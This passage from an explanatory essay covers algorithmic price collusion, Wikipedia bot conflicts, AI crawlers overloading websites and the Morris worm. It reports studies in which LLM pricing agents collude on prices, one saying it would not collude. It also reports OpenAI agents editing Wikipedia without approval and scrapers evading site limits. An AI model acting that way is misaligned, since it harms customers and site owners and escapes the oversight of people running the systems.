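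A simulation can't show that real firms' software does this. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where learning software became widely available in 2017. Germany collects and publishes the stations' prices, so researchers have good data and each station's software can follow its rivals' prices.

No public record shows which stations bought the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain how the team inferred which ones did. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures jumped within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, mostly in the summer of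 2017.

Stations that adopt pricing software may also differ in other ways, such as having more ambitious managers. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a stand-in for a decision at headquarters, which is less likely to reflect conditions at one station. On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. That counts against the innocent explanation that the software is better at estimating demand, since this would benefit a lone station too.

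In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Margins in those markets were almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted it. Stations also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, but the evidence is indirect because the team had no access to the software and could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the firms.

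### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market. In each of 300 periods, each agent received up to 100 periods of history and its own notes from the previous period, then set a price. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion, and the agents could affect each other only through prices.

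One version of the instructions repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. Another included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A shop owner could easily write either sentence without suspecting that it mattered. A February 2026 rerun of the first version with GPT-5.2 produced an average price of 1.79, just over two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

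The agents' notes sometimes mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. To test whether such text affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence in favour of undercutting lowered them by about as much. Telling the agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder, left prices almost unchanged and led to more mentions of price wars.

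Asking the program doesn't tell owners whether it will collude, either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

### Strategy or mistake

Critics of the early simulations reasonably objected on practical grounds that Q-learning takes far too long. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average at mid-range settings. If prices changed every five minutes, a firm would face about eight years of losses from random experiments. The researchers reply that prices begin to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train programs offline. When they paired programs with new partners, the programs settled down again in less than a tenth of the original time. Language models weaken the objection much further because they are already trained, and Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices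 within 300 periods.

High prices may not reflect a strategy at all. A program that explores too little may never collect data showing that undercutting its rival is profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reviews several results of this kind. In one, two identical programs without any randomness try the same prices at the same moments, so neither ever records its sales at a price below the other's. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices with an even simpler method, in which a program estimates how its sales depend on its price and then picks the most profitable price. If the estimate leaves out the rival's price and both firms happen to raise prices together, each loses few customers, so each program estimates that raising its price has little effect on its sales.

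Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts to answer this objection, and Tran and Yu (2026) apply a similar test more widely in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copy a running market, force a cut in one copy, and compare the rival's next moves in the two copies. They confirmed that Q-learning programs punish price cuts in the pricing game. In a simulated financial market, Q-learning programs also earned more than they would under competition, but when one deviated, its rival did not react. They earned more because they had mistakenly learned to avoid bold orders that had looked bad by chance.

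Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices. Only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts, and just two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Many of the other models followed crude rules, and some set relatively higher or lower prices when only the currency unit changed. This weakens part of the case made by Fish and colleagues, who had inferred punishment partly from the way the agents' prices moved together. Tran and Yu point out that a firm that cares only about the current period also lowers its price after a rival's cut, by roughly 30 to 45% of the cut. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with replaced notes, but that experiment tests whether worries in an agent's own notes raise its price, not whether its rival would retaliate.

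Results also depend on the algorithm. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) surveys methods that provably lead to competitive prices when all sellers use them. A no-regret algorithm does about as well over time as the best single price would have done in hindsight. It contains no explicit threat and seems like the sort of program a regulator should want.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that one seller's use of a no-regret algorithm does not guarantee competitive prices. In their model, a second seller responds to that algorithm with whatever pricing earns it the most. Prices end up within a constant factor of the monopoly price, even if the second seller only draws prices at random from fixed odds and never reacts to anything. For example, suppose the highest possible price is 1 and the cheaper seller gets every customer. The second seller charges 1 about 37% of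 the time and spreads the rest over lower prices, with odds such that the first seller earns about the same just below 1 as at any lower price down to 0.37. Slightly changing these odds then leads the first seller's algorithm to settle near 1. Each seller earns about 0.37, and customers pay about 74% of what a monopolist would charge. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, which would drive the price close to cost, even though neither has threatened the other.

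Some online retailers can change prices much more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows in a model that this alone can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium, since a slower firm has little reason to cut a price that a faster one will undercut within hours.

The objection that these prices don't really come from collusion may well be right in many cases, but customers pay the same whether the cause is a punishment strategy or a statistical mistake. A regulator would need a different remedy for each. The programs' owners have little reason to investigate the cause, because they profit from what their programs do together, unlike most of the firms caught up in the flash crash.

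### Why competition law struggles

Competition law mostly forbids agreements between competitors, and high prices are not in themselves illegal. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities look for meetings and messages because it is hard to be certain that a high price results from collusion, and nobody can inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head. Programs that learn separately leave no meetings or messages to find. In most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative therefore breaks no law, even if prices rise as a result. As of January 2026, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* still described tacit collusion as legal.

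The law is easier to apply when competitors use the same software supplier, because the supplier can act as the hub of an ordinary cartel. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, quotes an executive of RealPage, whose software helps American landlords set rents. Asked what part the software played in a 14.5% rise in Nashville rents, he answered, "I think it’s driving it, quite honestly." Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against the company in 2022 and 2023. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would limit RealPage's use of competitors' private data.

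Competitors that use the same pricing software do not necessarily break the law. In August 2025 a federal appeals court, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and makes such cases easier to bring. New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. The ruling and both laws concern tools that competitors share, and none clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn from public prices. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) shows in a model that even separate programs can weaken competition if they make similar predictions. Firms in the model sometimes gain by giving up accuracy to make their predictions more alike.

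Prosecutors have begun to press firms to understand the pricing programs they use. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, the Justice Department's Daniel Glad said, "'The model did it' is not compliance". It isn't obvious how a firm should comply. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could read the pricing rules in the code and prohibit those that favour collusion, but a language model has no such rules to read. Calvano and colleagues propose that courts obtain the programs and test them in a simulated market. Their own experiment with new partners suggests that the test would have to include the rivals' actual programs, as they were at the time.

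*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops an audit that doesn't require inspecting the seller's program. An auditor uses a seller's price records to calculate how much more the seller would have earned if, every time it charged a certain price, it had charged some other price instead. A seller in a cartel should fail this test because it passes up the profit from undercutting. If every seller passes, prices must be close to competitive. But in the example with the fixed odds, the first seller would pass and the second would fail. The regulator would then have to penalise the second seller, even though it had made no agreement, issued no threat and paid no attention to its rival's prices.

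## Wikipedia's editing bots and the dispute over whether they fight

Researchers can rarely inspect pricing software or even learn who uses it. The editing programs on Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia written by volunteers, are much more open. These programs, called bots, need approval before they run and have named operators, and anyone can look up every edit they have made. All of them are meant to maintain the encyclopedia, while trading and pricing programs serve rival firms.

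*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) reported that Wikipedia's editing bots undid one another's work for years. After the study appeared in the journal *PLOS ONE* in February 2017, the press wrote about bot wars. Later that year, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) repeated and extended the analysis and concluded that nearly all of the supposed fighting was routine upkeep.

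### How a bot gets approval

Bots remove vandalism, check spelling, look for copyright violations and maintain links between pages. In 2014 they made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions, and in some small languages they make more than half.

Each large edition of Wikipedia has its own rules for bots. On the English edition, an operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, and requests approval for a specific task. Wikipedia's bot policy requires the request to state precisely what the bot will do and show that other editors agree with the task. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers with programming experience, usually allows a short trial before deciding. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, other editors comment, and the group approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually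 needs a new request. The policy encourages operators to publish their code but doesn't require it, and many bots run on the same open-source toolkit.

The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits after approval and has to answer complaints. The bot must attach a short summary to each edit and should make no more than twenty edits a minute without special permission. Many bots have a stop button on their user page, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions.

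The committee can make mistakes too. For a time, anyone with the right experience could join it without a vote. According to The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), that experiment ended after a self-nominated member rushed through approval of a bot that did not follow the rules.

### Counting reverts

A revert restores an earlier version of a page, undoing the edits made since. Researchers can find reverts without reading the pages by computing a hash, a short code derived from the full text, for every version. Two versions with the same hash almost certainly have the same text. If a page changes from X to Y and back to X, the editor who restored X has reverted the editor who wrote Y.

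Tsvetkova and colleagues used this method on 13 language editions, from Wikipedia's launch in 2001 to 2010 or, for some editions, 2011. They started with 6,627 accounts that looked like bots, checked the user pages, and kept 1,549 bots that they could link to an owner. The table gives some of their results. The bot rows count only reverts of other bots, and the last row counts only reverts between humans.

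| Editors | Average reverts per editor | Reverts per 1,000 edits | Pairs with reverts in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots, English | 105 | 2 | 46% |
| Bots, German | 24 | 4 | 43% |
| Bots, Portuguese | 185 | 6 | 57% |
| Humans, English | 3 | 79 | 9% |

The per-bot averages that attracted attention mostly reflect how much bots edit. Portuguese bots reverted one another almost eight times as often as German bots, but the difference per edit is small. English bots had a lower rate of reverts per edit than German bots, and human editors had a far higher rate than all three groups of bots.

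The last column is better evidence of conflict. When one human reverted another, the second seldom reverted the first, while about half of the bot pairs had reverts in both directions. To study how this developed, the researchers drew a line for each pair that rises by one when bot A reverts bot B and falls by one when B reverts A. They then calculated two numbers from the line:

- Imbalance is the difference between the two bots' reverts divided by their total. If A reverts B three times and B reverts A twice, it is 1/5.
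- Reciprocity is the number of times the line changes direction, divided by the most times it could. If those five reverts alternate, it changes direction four times out of a possible four, which gives 1.

Bots had lower imbalance and higher reciprocity than humans. They were also slower, with a typical gap of about a month between successive reverts, and some exchanges went on for years.

Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that Wikipedia's bots "behave and interact as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans". The researchers thought this was probably because people create and run bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners. According to the University of Oxford press release, the long conflicts suggested that people were failing to spot problems early enough. But the researchers reported that disagreements made up a small part of what bots did, and that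 most involved bots that maintain links between language editions. A central database took over those links in 2013, and the researchers believed the conflict then ended.

### Why upkeep looks like a fight

That change of database led to the largest bot fight on record, if every revert counts as an attack. Wikipedia articles used to contain hidden links to the same article in other languages, and bots kept these links up to date. Once the new database, Wikidata, held the links, the hidden copies were redundant. In February 2013, Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia's German branch, asked for permission to have his program Addbot delete them, and the approvals group agreed within two days. In March, Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in under three weeks. Nobody disputed those edits, which were just no longer needed.

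Addbot ran too late to be in the first study's data, but Geiger and Halfaker also traced an older case that that study's researchers had mentioned to journalists, involving the article on relations between Japan and the United States. Wikipedia has many redirects, which are pages that only send the reader to an article under another title. One redirect, "Japan-United States relations", had a hyphen in its title and led to the article, whose title had a longer dash.

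1. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article, adding spaces around the dash. The redirect still led to the old title, which now forwarded readers to the new one, so they had to pass through two redirects.
2. Within five hours Xqbot, which repairs such double redirects, changed the hyphen page to lead straight to the new title.
3. Later that year another editor removed the spaces again, citing Wikipedia's style guide. This created a new double redirect.
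4. DarknessBot, which does the same job with the same code, changed the hyphen page to lead to the title without spaces.

DarknessBot had restored the exact text from before Xqbot's edit, which counts as a revert by the usual definition. Within minutes, it made 24 more such reverts on other redirects to the same article. Either bot would have made the same edits in the other's place, so any disagreement was between people, over the spaces around a dash.

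Many other tasks also produce reverts between bots. When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice and another removes it when the lock expires, often after exactly 7 or 30 days. Some bots report vandals to a page that administrators check, and others clear each report once someone has dealt with it. That page alone had nearly 55,000 reverts between bots.

### How much conflict remained

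Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven Wikipedia language editions, up to the end of 2016. Half undid an edit at least 62 days old. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot did not respond with a revert on the same page.

In the first study, Tsvetkova and colleagues counted each pair's reverts across all articles together, so their finding that about half of the pairs had mutual reverts does not necessarily contradict this result. Suppose two redirect bots have each undone 50 of the other's edits, on 100 different pages and in random order. Their imbalance is 0 and their reciprocity is about 0.5, so they look like well-matched opponents, even though neither has responded to the other on any page.

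To find out what the reverts were for, Geiger and Halfaker read individual cases and then sorted the rest by the summaries bots attach to their edits. They wrote more than 60 text patterns, each typical of one kind of work, and checked random samples of the edits each pattern matched. Repairs to redirects and work on links between languages made up 95.8% of the reverts. Even if every revert they could not classify was a fight, conflict would account for at most 4%.

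For a closer estimate, they counted reverts that were made within 180 days of the original edit and were part of an exchange between two bots on the same page. About 30,600 reverts met both conditions, but some 27,600 of these were routine work, such as redirects that people had renamed back and forth. The other 3,007, about 0.5% of all the reverts, were known fights, reverts labelled as such in the bot's own summary, or unclassified cases. A researcher who had only the times and the bots' names would therefore have overestimated the amount of conflict about tenfold, even with a sensible filter. The count of 18,520 sudden price moves in US shares has a similar weakness.

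The 0.5% figure has weaknesses as an answer to the first study. It covers a longer period, and the mass removal of old links inflated the total number of reverts. English articles had over seven times as many reverts between bots in 2013 as in 2010 because of this removal. The share of real conflict could have been higher in the years Tsvetkova and colleagues examined. Geiger and Halfaker themselves suggest that conflicts may have become rarer as the approval rules matured.

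Geiger and Halfaker's evidence is also weaker for links between languages, where the first study found most of its disagreement. Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected that language editions with different naming conventions were causing conflicting changes to these links. A bot's edit summary might look the same in such a conflict as in ordinary upkeep. Geiger and Halfaker worked mainly in English and concede that they could not examine other languages as deeply. Both had also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, and this gave them the knowledge to interpret the records and perhaps some sympathy for the people who run the bots. They published their data and code so that others could check the classification.

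None of this rescues the assumption that a revert means a fight.

### Two bots that really did conflict

Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical index pages of mathematicians and mathematical topics. A Wikipedia link can display text that differs from the title of the page it leads to, and Mathbot always wrote out both the title and the displayed text, even when they were identical. FrescoBot tidied link code and removed such repetitions. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened the links on an index page, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update.

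This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts on a single page. The two developers had never disagreed about anything, and neither bot had a fault that would have appeared if it were tested alone. Readers saw the same page either way, which may be why nobody noticed for so long. Then someone raised the matter on a discussion page, and a developer fixed it.

Anyone who compared the two bots' tasks could have predicted the loop, but bots are approved one task at a time. The loop was slow enough to do little harm before someone found it. A faster loop ran in July 2016, when a bug made Cyberbot II delete part of a reference each time it tried to add an archived copy of a dead web page. AnomieBOT repaired the broken references, and Cyberbot II broke them again, 396 times on 15 pages. Several editors complained to Cyberbot II's developer, who switched it off, fixed the bug, restarted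 it and posted an explanation.

Another dispute about Mathbot was harder to settle because the people involved wanted different things. Its index pages linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list several articles with similar names. Mathematics editors found these links useful, but they went against Wikipedia's guidelines, so other bots kept replacing them. The operators could not agree on whose bot should change, so they took the question to a wider discussion, where dozens of participants wrote 17,500 words over two months. Eventually, Mathbot followed the guidelines in the encyclopedia's own lists and kept separate lists for the mathematics editors elsewhere on the site. The power companies in Chiodo and Müller's example had no similar forum for agreeing on a goal for the whole grid.

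### Working out what happened afterwards

Geiger and Halfaker found that Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and resolved every real bot conflict the two researchers examined. They could establish this years later because the site keeps every version of a page, the summary of each edit, each bot operator's request for approval and the discussions about it. The request describes what the bot is for, and its operator is usually available to answer questions, whereas investigators of the flash crash did not have the trading programs' rules.

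The written record still needs checking against the edits themselves. While Cyberbot II was deleting references, its summaries said that it was rescuing them.

These advantages also depend on operators following the rules. In October, Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia without disclosure or approval, and that the foundation was concerned about how much effort it had taken to uncover this.

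## Web crawlers and the overloading of public websites

Far more programs read Wikipedia than edit it, and reading needs no approval. A crawler is a program that downloads a web page, then the pages it links to, and so on until it has covered the site or reached a limit its operator set. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, archives use them to preserve pages, and AI companies use them to gather text and pictures for training models. The site's owner pays for the computing each download takes.

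*The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Google's Illyes, traces the first remedy to 1994, when crawlers overwhelmed Martijn Koster's website. Koster proposed that site owners publish a file, robots.txt, listing the parts of the site crawlers should stay out of. The rules can apply to all crawlers or only to those the file names. Search engines adopted the idea, and in 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, made it a proposed standard.

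Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. The standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022), describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". Each crawler checks the file itself and supplies its own name, so an operator can ignore the file or give the name of an ordinary web browser. The rules also cover only which pages a crawler may fetch, not how fast or how often, so crawlers can overload a site even if they all obey the file.

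### How modest crawlers add up

Suppose *N* crawlers each fetch all *P* pages of a site once every *T* seconds. Together they send *N* × *P* / *T* requests a second.

A site that hosts programming projects can easily reach 2 million pages if it gives every version of every file its own address. If each crawler requests every page once every 30 days, it sends about 0.77 requests a second. Suppose the server can build 20 pages a second and human readers need 5 of those, leaving 15 for crawlers. Nineteen crawlers use 14.7 of them, and the site works normally. A twentieth raises total demand to 20.4 requests a second. The queue then grows by more than 1,500 requests an hour, and readers wait in it along with the crawlers.

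One of these crawlers, tested alone, would use less than 4% of the server's capacity. Its operator doesn't know how many others there are or how often they visit. If they all halved their interval between visits to 15 days, the server could handle only nine of them. With forty crawlers on the original schedule, the server would receive about 36 requests a second, and if one operator withdrew, this would fall only to 35. The crawlers can cause the same overload as a deliberate attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, without anyone intending it.

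One company can also run several crawlers. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 talk to internet engineers, Petrillo and Müller reported that big companies do not always know about all of their own crawling, and that several teams at one company may take the same data.

### Why crawlers cost more than readers

The Wikimedia Foundation caches pages, keeping copies of recently requested ones in data centres around the world. A page that nobody nearby has requested recently must come from a core data centre, which costs more. Readers mostly request the same popular pages, while crawlers request everything, including pages hardly anyone reads.

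*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, which core data centres have to serve. If both shares count the same requests, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to need a core data centre. The Wikimedia team noticed the problem while moving to new systems, when they saw that only a fraction of the resource-intensive traffic ran the scripts in a page as a browser does.

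They also found that the bandwidth used for downloading pictures, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers, which are crawlers that copy material in bulk. The foundation has sometimes repeated this figure as if it covered all bandwidth. The extra load left less capacity for sudden surges. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, some of Wikimedia's connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some users, although the foundation had built its network to handle such events.

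HaeB, a Wikipedia editor who commented under the article, thought the foundation was partly at fault. It asks people who want all of Wikipedia's text to download it as one package, but for over a decade it had offered no such package for its images, so anyone who wanted them had to scrape them. Mueller replied that scrapers also take material that is available in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site.

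### Sites that went down

Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use, run large sites on small budgets. According to LibreNews' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* (2025), crawlers that ignored robots.txt caused severe outages at SourceHut, a site where programmers store and share code. Days later, a crawler overwhelmed the code-hosting site of KDE, which makes desktop software for Linux. Its requests came from addresses belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba, but Alibaba rents out computers, so someone else may have run the crawler.

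Engineers left a fuller record of a May 2026 outage at the Wikidata Query Service, which lets the public query Wikimedia's database of facts. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), scrapers sent so many queries that the service began to time out. A safeguard then turned away some requests, including those from the program that supplies the service with new edits, so its data became out of date. This triggered another safeguard on Wikidata's main site, which slows down requests when the query service falls behind. At the worst point, half of outside queries timed out and six servers had data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

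On a Friday, the engineers limited the scrapers they could identify, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had looked for scrapers in a sample of one in 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites, and the sample had missed one. On Monday they found that scraper in the service's own logs and blocked it, and timeouts returned to their usual rate.

In October the foundation announced that hundreds of thousands of queries to the service had come from agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage.

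These cases only partly match the worked example. LibreNews blamed one crawler for KDE's trouble, and the query service recovered after engineers blocked one more scraper. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, changed its API limits in July 2026 to keep its service stable as usage grew. According to Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026), the changes would affect only a small number of users, who sent many complex requests from several addresses. Checking a single program could have caught behaviour like this. The steady growth in Wikimedia's traffic is better evidence of the combined load from many crawlers.

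### How much traffic is automated

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, announced that automated programs now made 57.5% of requests for web content, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). Cloudflare can observe a great deal of traffic because more than a fifth of the web uses its network. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) also used Cloudflare's data but put bots at 35.5% of all requests from July to September, up from 30.1% a year earlier.

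The two figures seem to differ mainly in which requests they include. Prince's figure covers requests for the pages themselves, according to PPC Land. The lower figure also includes requests for pictures, scripts and other files, which a reader's browser fetches by the dozen and a crawler often skips.

Prince blamed AI agents for the surge, but the requests that Cloudflare can sort by purpose provide little support for this claim. The table shows each purpose's share of AI crawler requests, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026*.

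| Purpose | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering training data | 40.8% | 47.6% |
| Mixed | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Search | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Fetching a page for a user | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Undeclared | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The share of fetches made for users doubled but remained below 4%. The true share could be higher, because an agent that operates an ordinary browser can pass for a person, and some of the mixed crawling also serves users. The shares also depend on how Cloudflare labels crawling. When it revised its categories, about 8% of August's AI crawling moved from search to training, though the crawlers' behavior had not changed.

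Training crawls and fetches for users put different demands on a site. Cloudflare found in July 2025 that fetches for users rose and fell with the time of day, while training crawls had no clear cycle. A crawler's operator can run a training crawl at quiet hours or replace it with a bulk download, but a fetch for a user waiting for an answer has to happen at once, often when many human readers are also using the site. Agents can also get stuck. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times.

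Some bots evade detection and inflate the count of human readers. Wikipedia recorded unusually high readership in May and June 2025, much of it from Brazil. After the Wikimedia Foundation improved its bot detection, staff attributed a large part of the increase to bots that imitated people, according to heise online's article *Wikipedia*.

### What site owners tried

Site owners first blocked crawlers by name or address, or limited how many requests each could make. From July 2025, Cloudflare blocked AI training crawlers by default on sites that newly joined its network. TechnologyChecker found that the share of crawler requests ending in a refusal or similar error rose from 14% to 37% in a year. Some of these errors mean a page doesn't exist, but an increase this large suggests much more blocking. Bots' share of all requests kept growing anyway, because a refused request still counts as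 a request and the crawler can try again.

Some operators responded by disguising their crawlers. According to Wikimedia's *MediaWiki Product Insights/Responsible Reuse*, scrapers increasingly send their requests through household internet connections, so measures against them also affect real readers. Google is especially hard for site owners to block because it uses one crawler for both search and AI. A site that blocks the crawler also disappears from Google's search results. According to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, those results supply about 88% of referrals from other sites.

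Download limits can seriously hinder archiving. Wikimedia's 2025 policy asks bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second. Its collection had 144 million files at the time. Assuming an average file size of 4 megabytes, one complete copy would take nearly six years at that rate. HaeB worried about this because the right to copy the whole project and start again elsewhere protects Wikipedia's volunteers against bad management.

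Other sites make a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before they show a page. Anubis, a free program that SourceHut and other projects use, requires the browser to find a number that, combined with a given text, produces a hash starting with several zeros. Crawlers that can't run the puzzle don't get the page. The only known way to find the number is to try one after another. If the hash must start with four zeros in base 16, this takes about 65,000 attempts on average, which is little work for one reader's browser but adds up for a crawler operator who has to repeat it on thousands of sites.

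Anubis filters out many bots, but Slashdot relayed reports that phone users waited up to two minutes for its puzzle to finish. Crawlers can also adapt. In August 2026, one got past a software project's gate because the gate's list of known bots had a misplaced capital letter. Archives must either get an exception from the site's owner or solve the puzzles themselves. SourceHut wants archives to keep their access, and DeVault (2025), in *You cannot have our user's data*, pointed out that SourceHut's terms allow automated copying for archives and open-access research.

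With payment per crawl, a site quotes the crawler a price before it supplies a page. At a tenth of a cent per page, one pass over the site in the worked example would cost $2,000, so crawler operators would have a reason to skip pages that hadn't changed. Weiss and colleagues, who work for Cloudflare and so have an interest in this market, count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They give no figures on whether the companies that pay now crawl less. Readers lose nothing directly, but a small archive that crawls the web may be unable to pay. Wikimedia has sold high-volume access to companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Mining the commons* argues that such deals can be seen as sensible cost recovery but come uncomfortably close to fencing off a shared resource.

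A price or an exception is only useful if the site knows who is making the request. Petrillo and Müller noted that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". With signed identities, a crawler attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, and the site checks it against a key that the operator has published. Weiss and colleagues want such identification to become standard, along with a statement of what each crawl is for. These proposals have not yet changed crawling much, since more than a third of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network still mixes several purposes. Signatures also don't help a site detect a crawler that poses as a person. If sites admitted only signed crawlers, they would shut out a student or volunteer archivist who hadn't registered a key.

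### An old problem at a new size

This looks like the overuse of a shared resource that has no price, a familiar problem in economics. Copying an article leaves it intact but takes server time. The operator of the twentieth crawler gets a complete copy of the site, while the owner and the readers bear nearly all the burden. DeVault, SourceHut's founder, complained about this in a post titled "Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face".

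On this view the overload was foreseeable, and Koster's experience in 1994 strongly supports that. Voluntary rules worked tolerably for years afterward. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory describes a period when crawlers generally respected robots.txt, identified themselves and kept to reasonable speeds. Such restraint was easier when fewer companies wanted to copy the whole web.

People were much worse at predicting when the load would arrive and how large it would be. In March 2026 Prince, who had better data than almost anyone, expected bots to overtake people in 2027, but it happened three months after his prediction. Not everyone missed the growth, though. According to HaeB, a member of Wikimedia's research staff was already working in 2023 on releasing image collections for AI developers, and in April 2024 the foundation decided not to prioritize this work. Each AI company could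 also have known its own plans, but nobody outside could add them all up.

The lack of a price is only part of the explanation. Operators who evade a site's limit may not intend an outage, but they know that the owner wants them to slow down. In the Wikidata outage, scrapers created the load, but two of Wikimedia's own safeguards spread the problem to the main site. Its engineers had access to both safeguards and could have found that connection in advance. They have since prepared a change that exempts the updating program from the query service's limits.

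## Worms and botnets that their own makers cannot recall

A worm is a program that runs on its own and copies itself from one computer to another. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that take orders from an operator, who may use them to send spam or flood a website with requests. Many botnets grow through worms.

Worms and botnets, unlike the programs in the earlier cases, are hostile. They run on other people's machines without permission, and nobody vetted them, although manufacturers had approved the sale of the cameras and routers they infect. Because the harm is often intended, they are weak evidence that no one wanted the outcome, but they are a better test of whether anyone could stop it, since some makers tried to stop their own programs and failed.

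### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the internet, which linked about 60,000 computers at the time. According to the ruling in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), he wanted to show how weak the network's security was, and he meant the worm to use so little computing time that it would not disturb anyone's work. The code fits this account, since *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports nothing in it that would deliberately damage a computer.

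The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris feared that other programmers would make their machines falsely report one, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts in one night, enough for about 30 extra copies at that ratio. Spafford describes the code slightly differently, with one copy in seven never checking, but he also thinks these extra copies were probably the main cause of the overload.

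Each extra copy tried to infect more machines, which created a feedback loop. Morris had expected the copies to disappear when computers were shut down, which typically happened every week or two. But within an hour or so of infection, a machine at the University of Utah had about a hundred processes waiting to run, when fewer than ten was normal.

When Morris realised what was happening, he phoned a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. the friend posted an anonymous warning that began "There may be a virus loose on the internet" and explained how to stop it. The worm had overloaded the network so badly that the message took well over 24 hours to get through. Morris had also not given the worm any way to receive commands, so he couldn't order it to stop.

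Other people stopped the worm. Researchers at Berkeley had a first set of countermeasures by early the next morning, but these fixes reached some sites late because administrators had disconnected their machines for safety. Most machines were back online by 8 November, and the last known copies were still attempting to spread in early December. Dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction because the law required proof that he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage.

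### How little time Slammer left

A simple equation describes the spread of a worm that tries addresses at random:

d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*)

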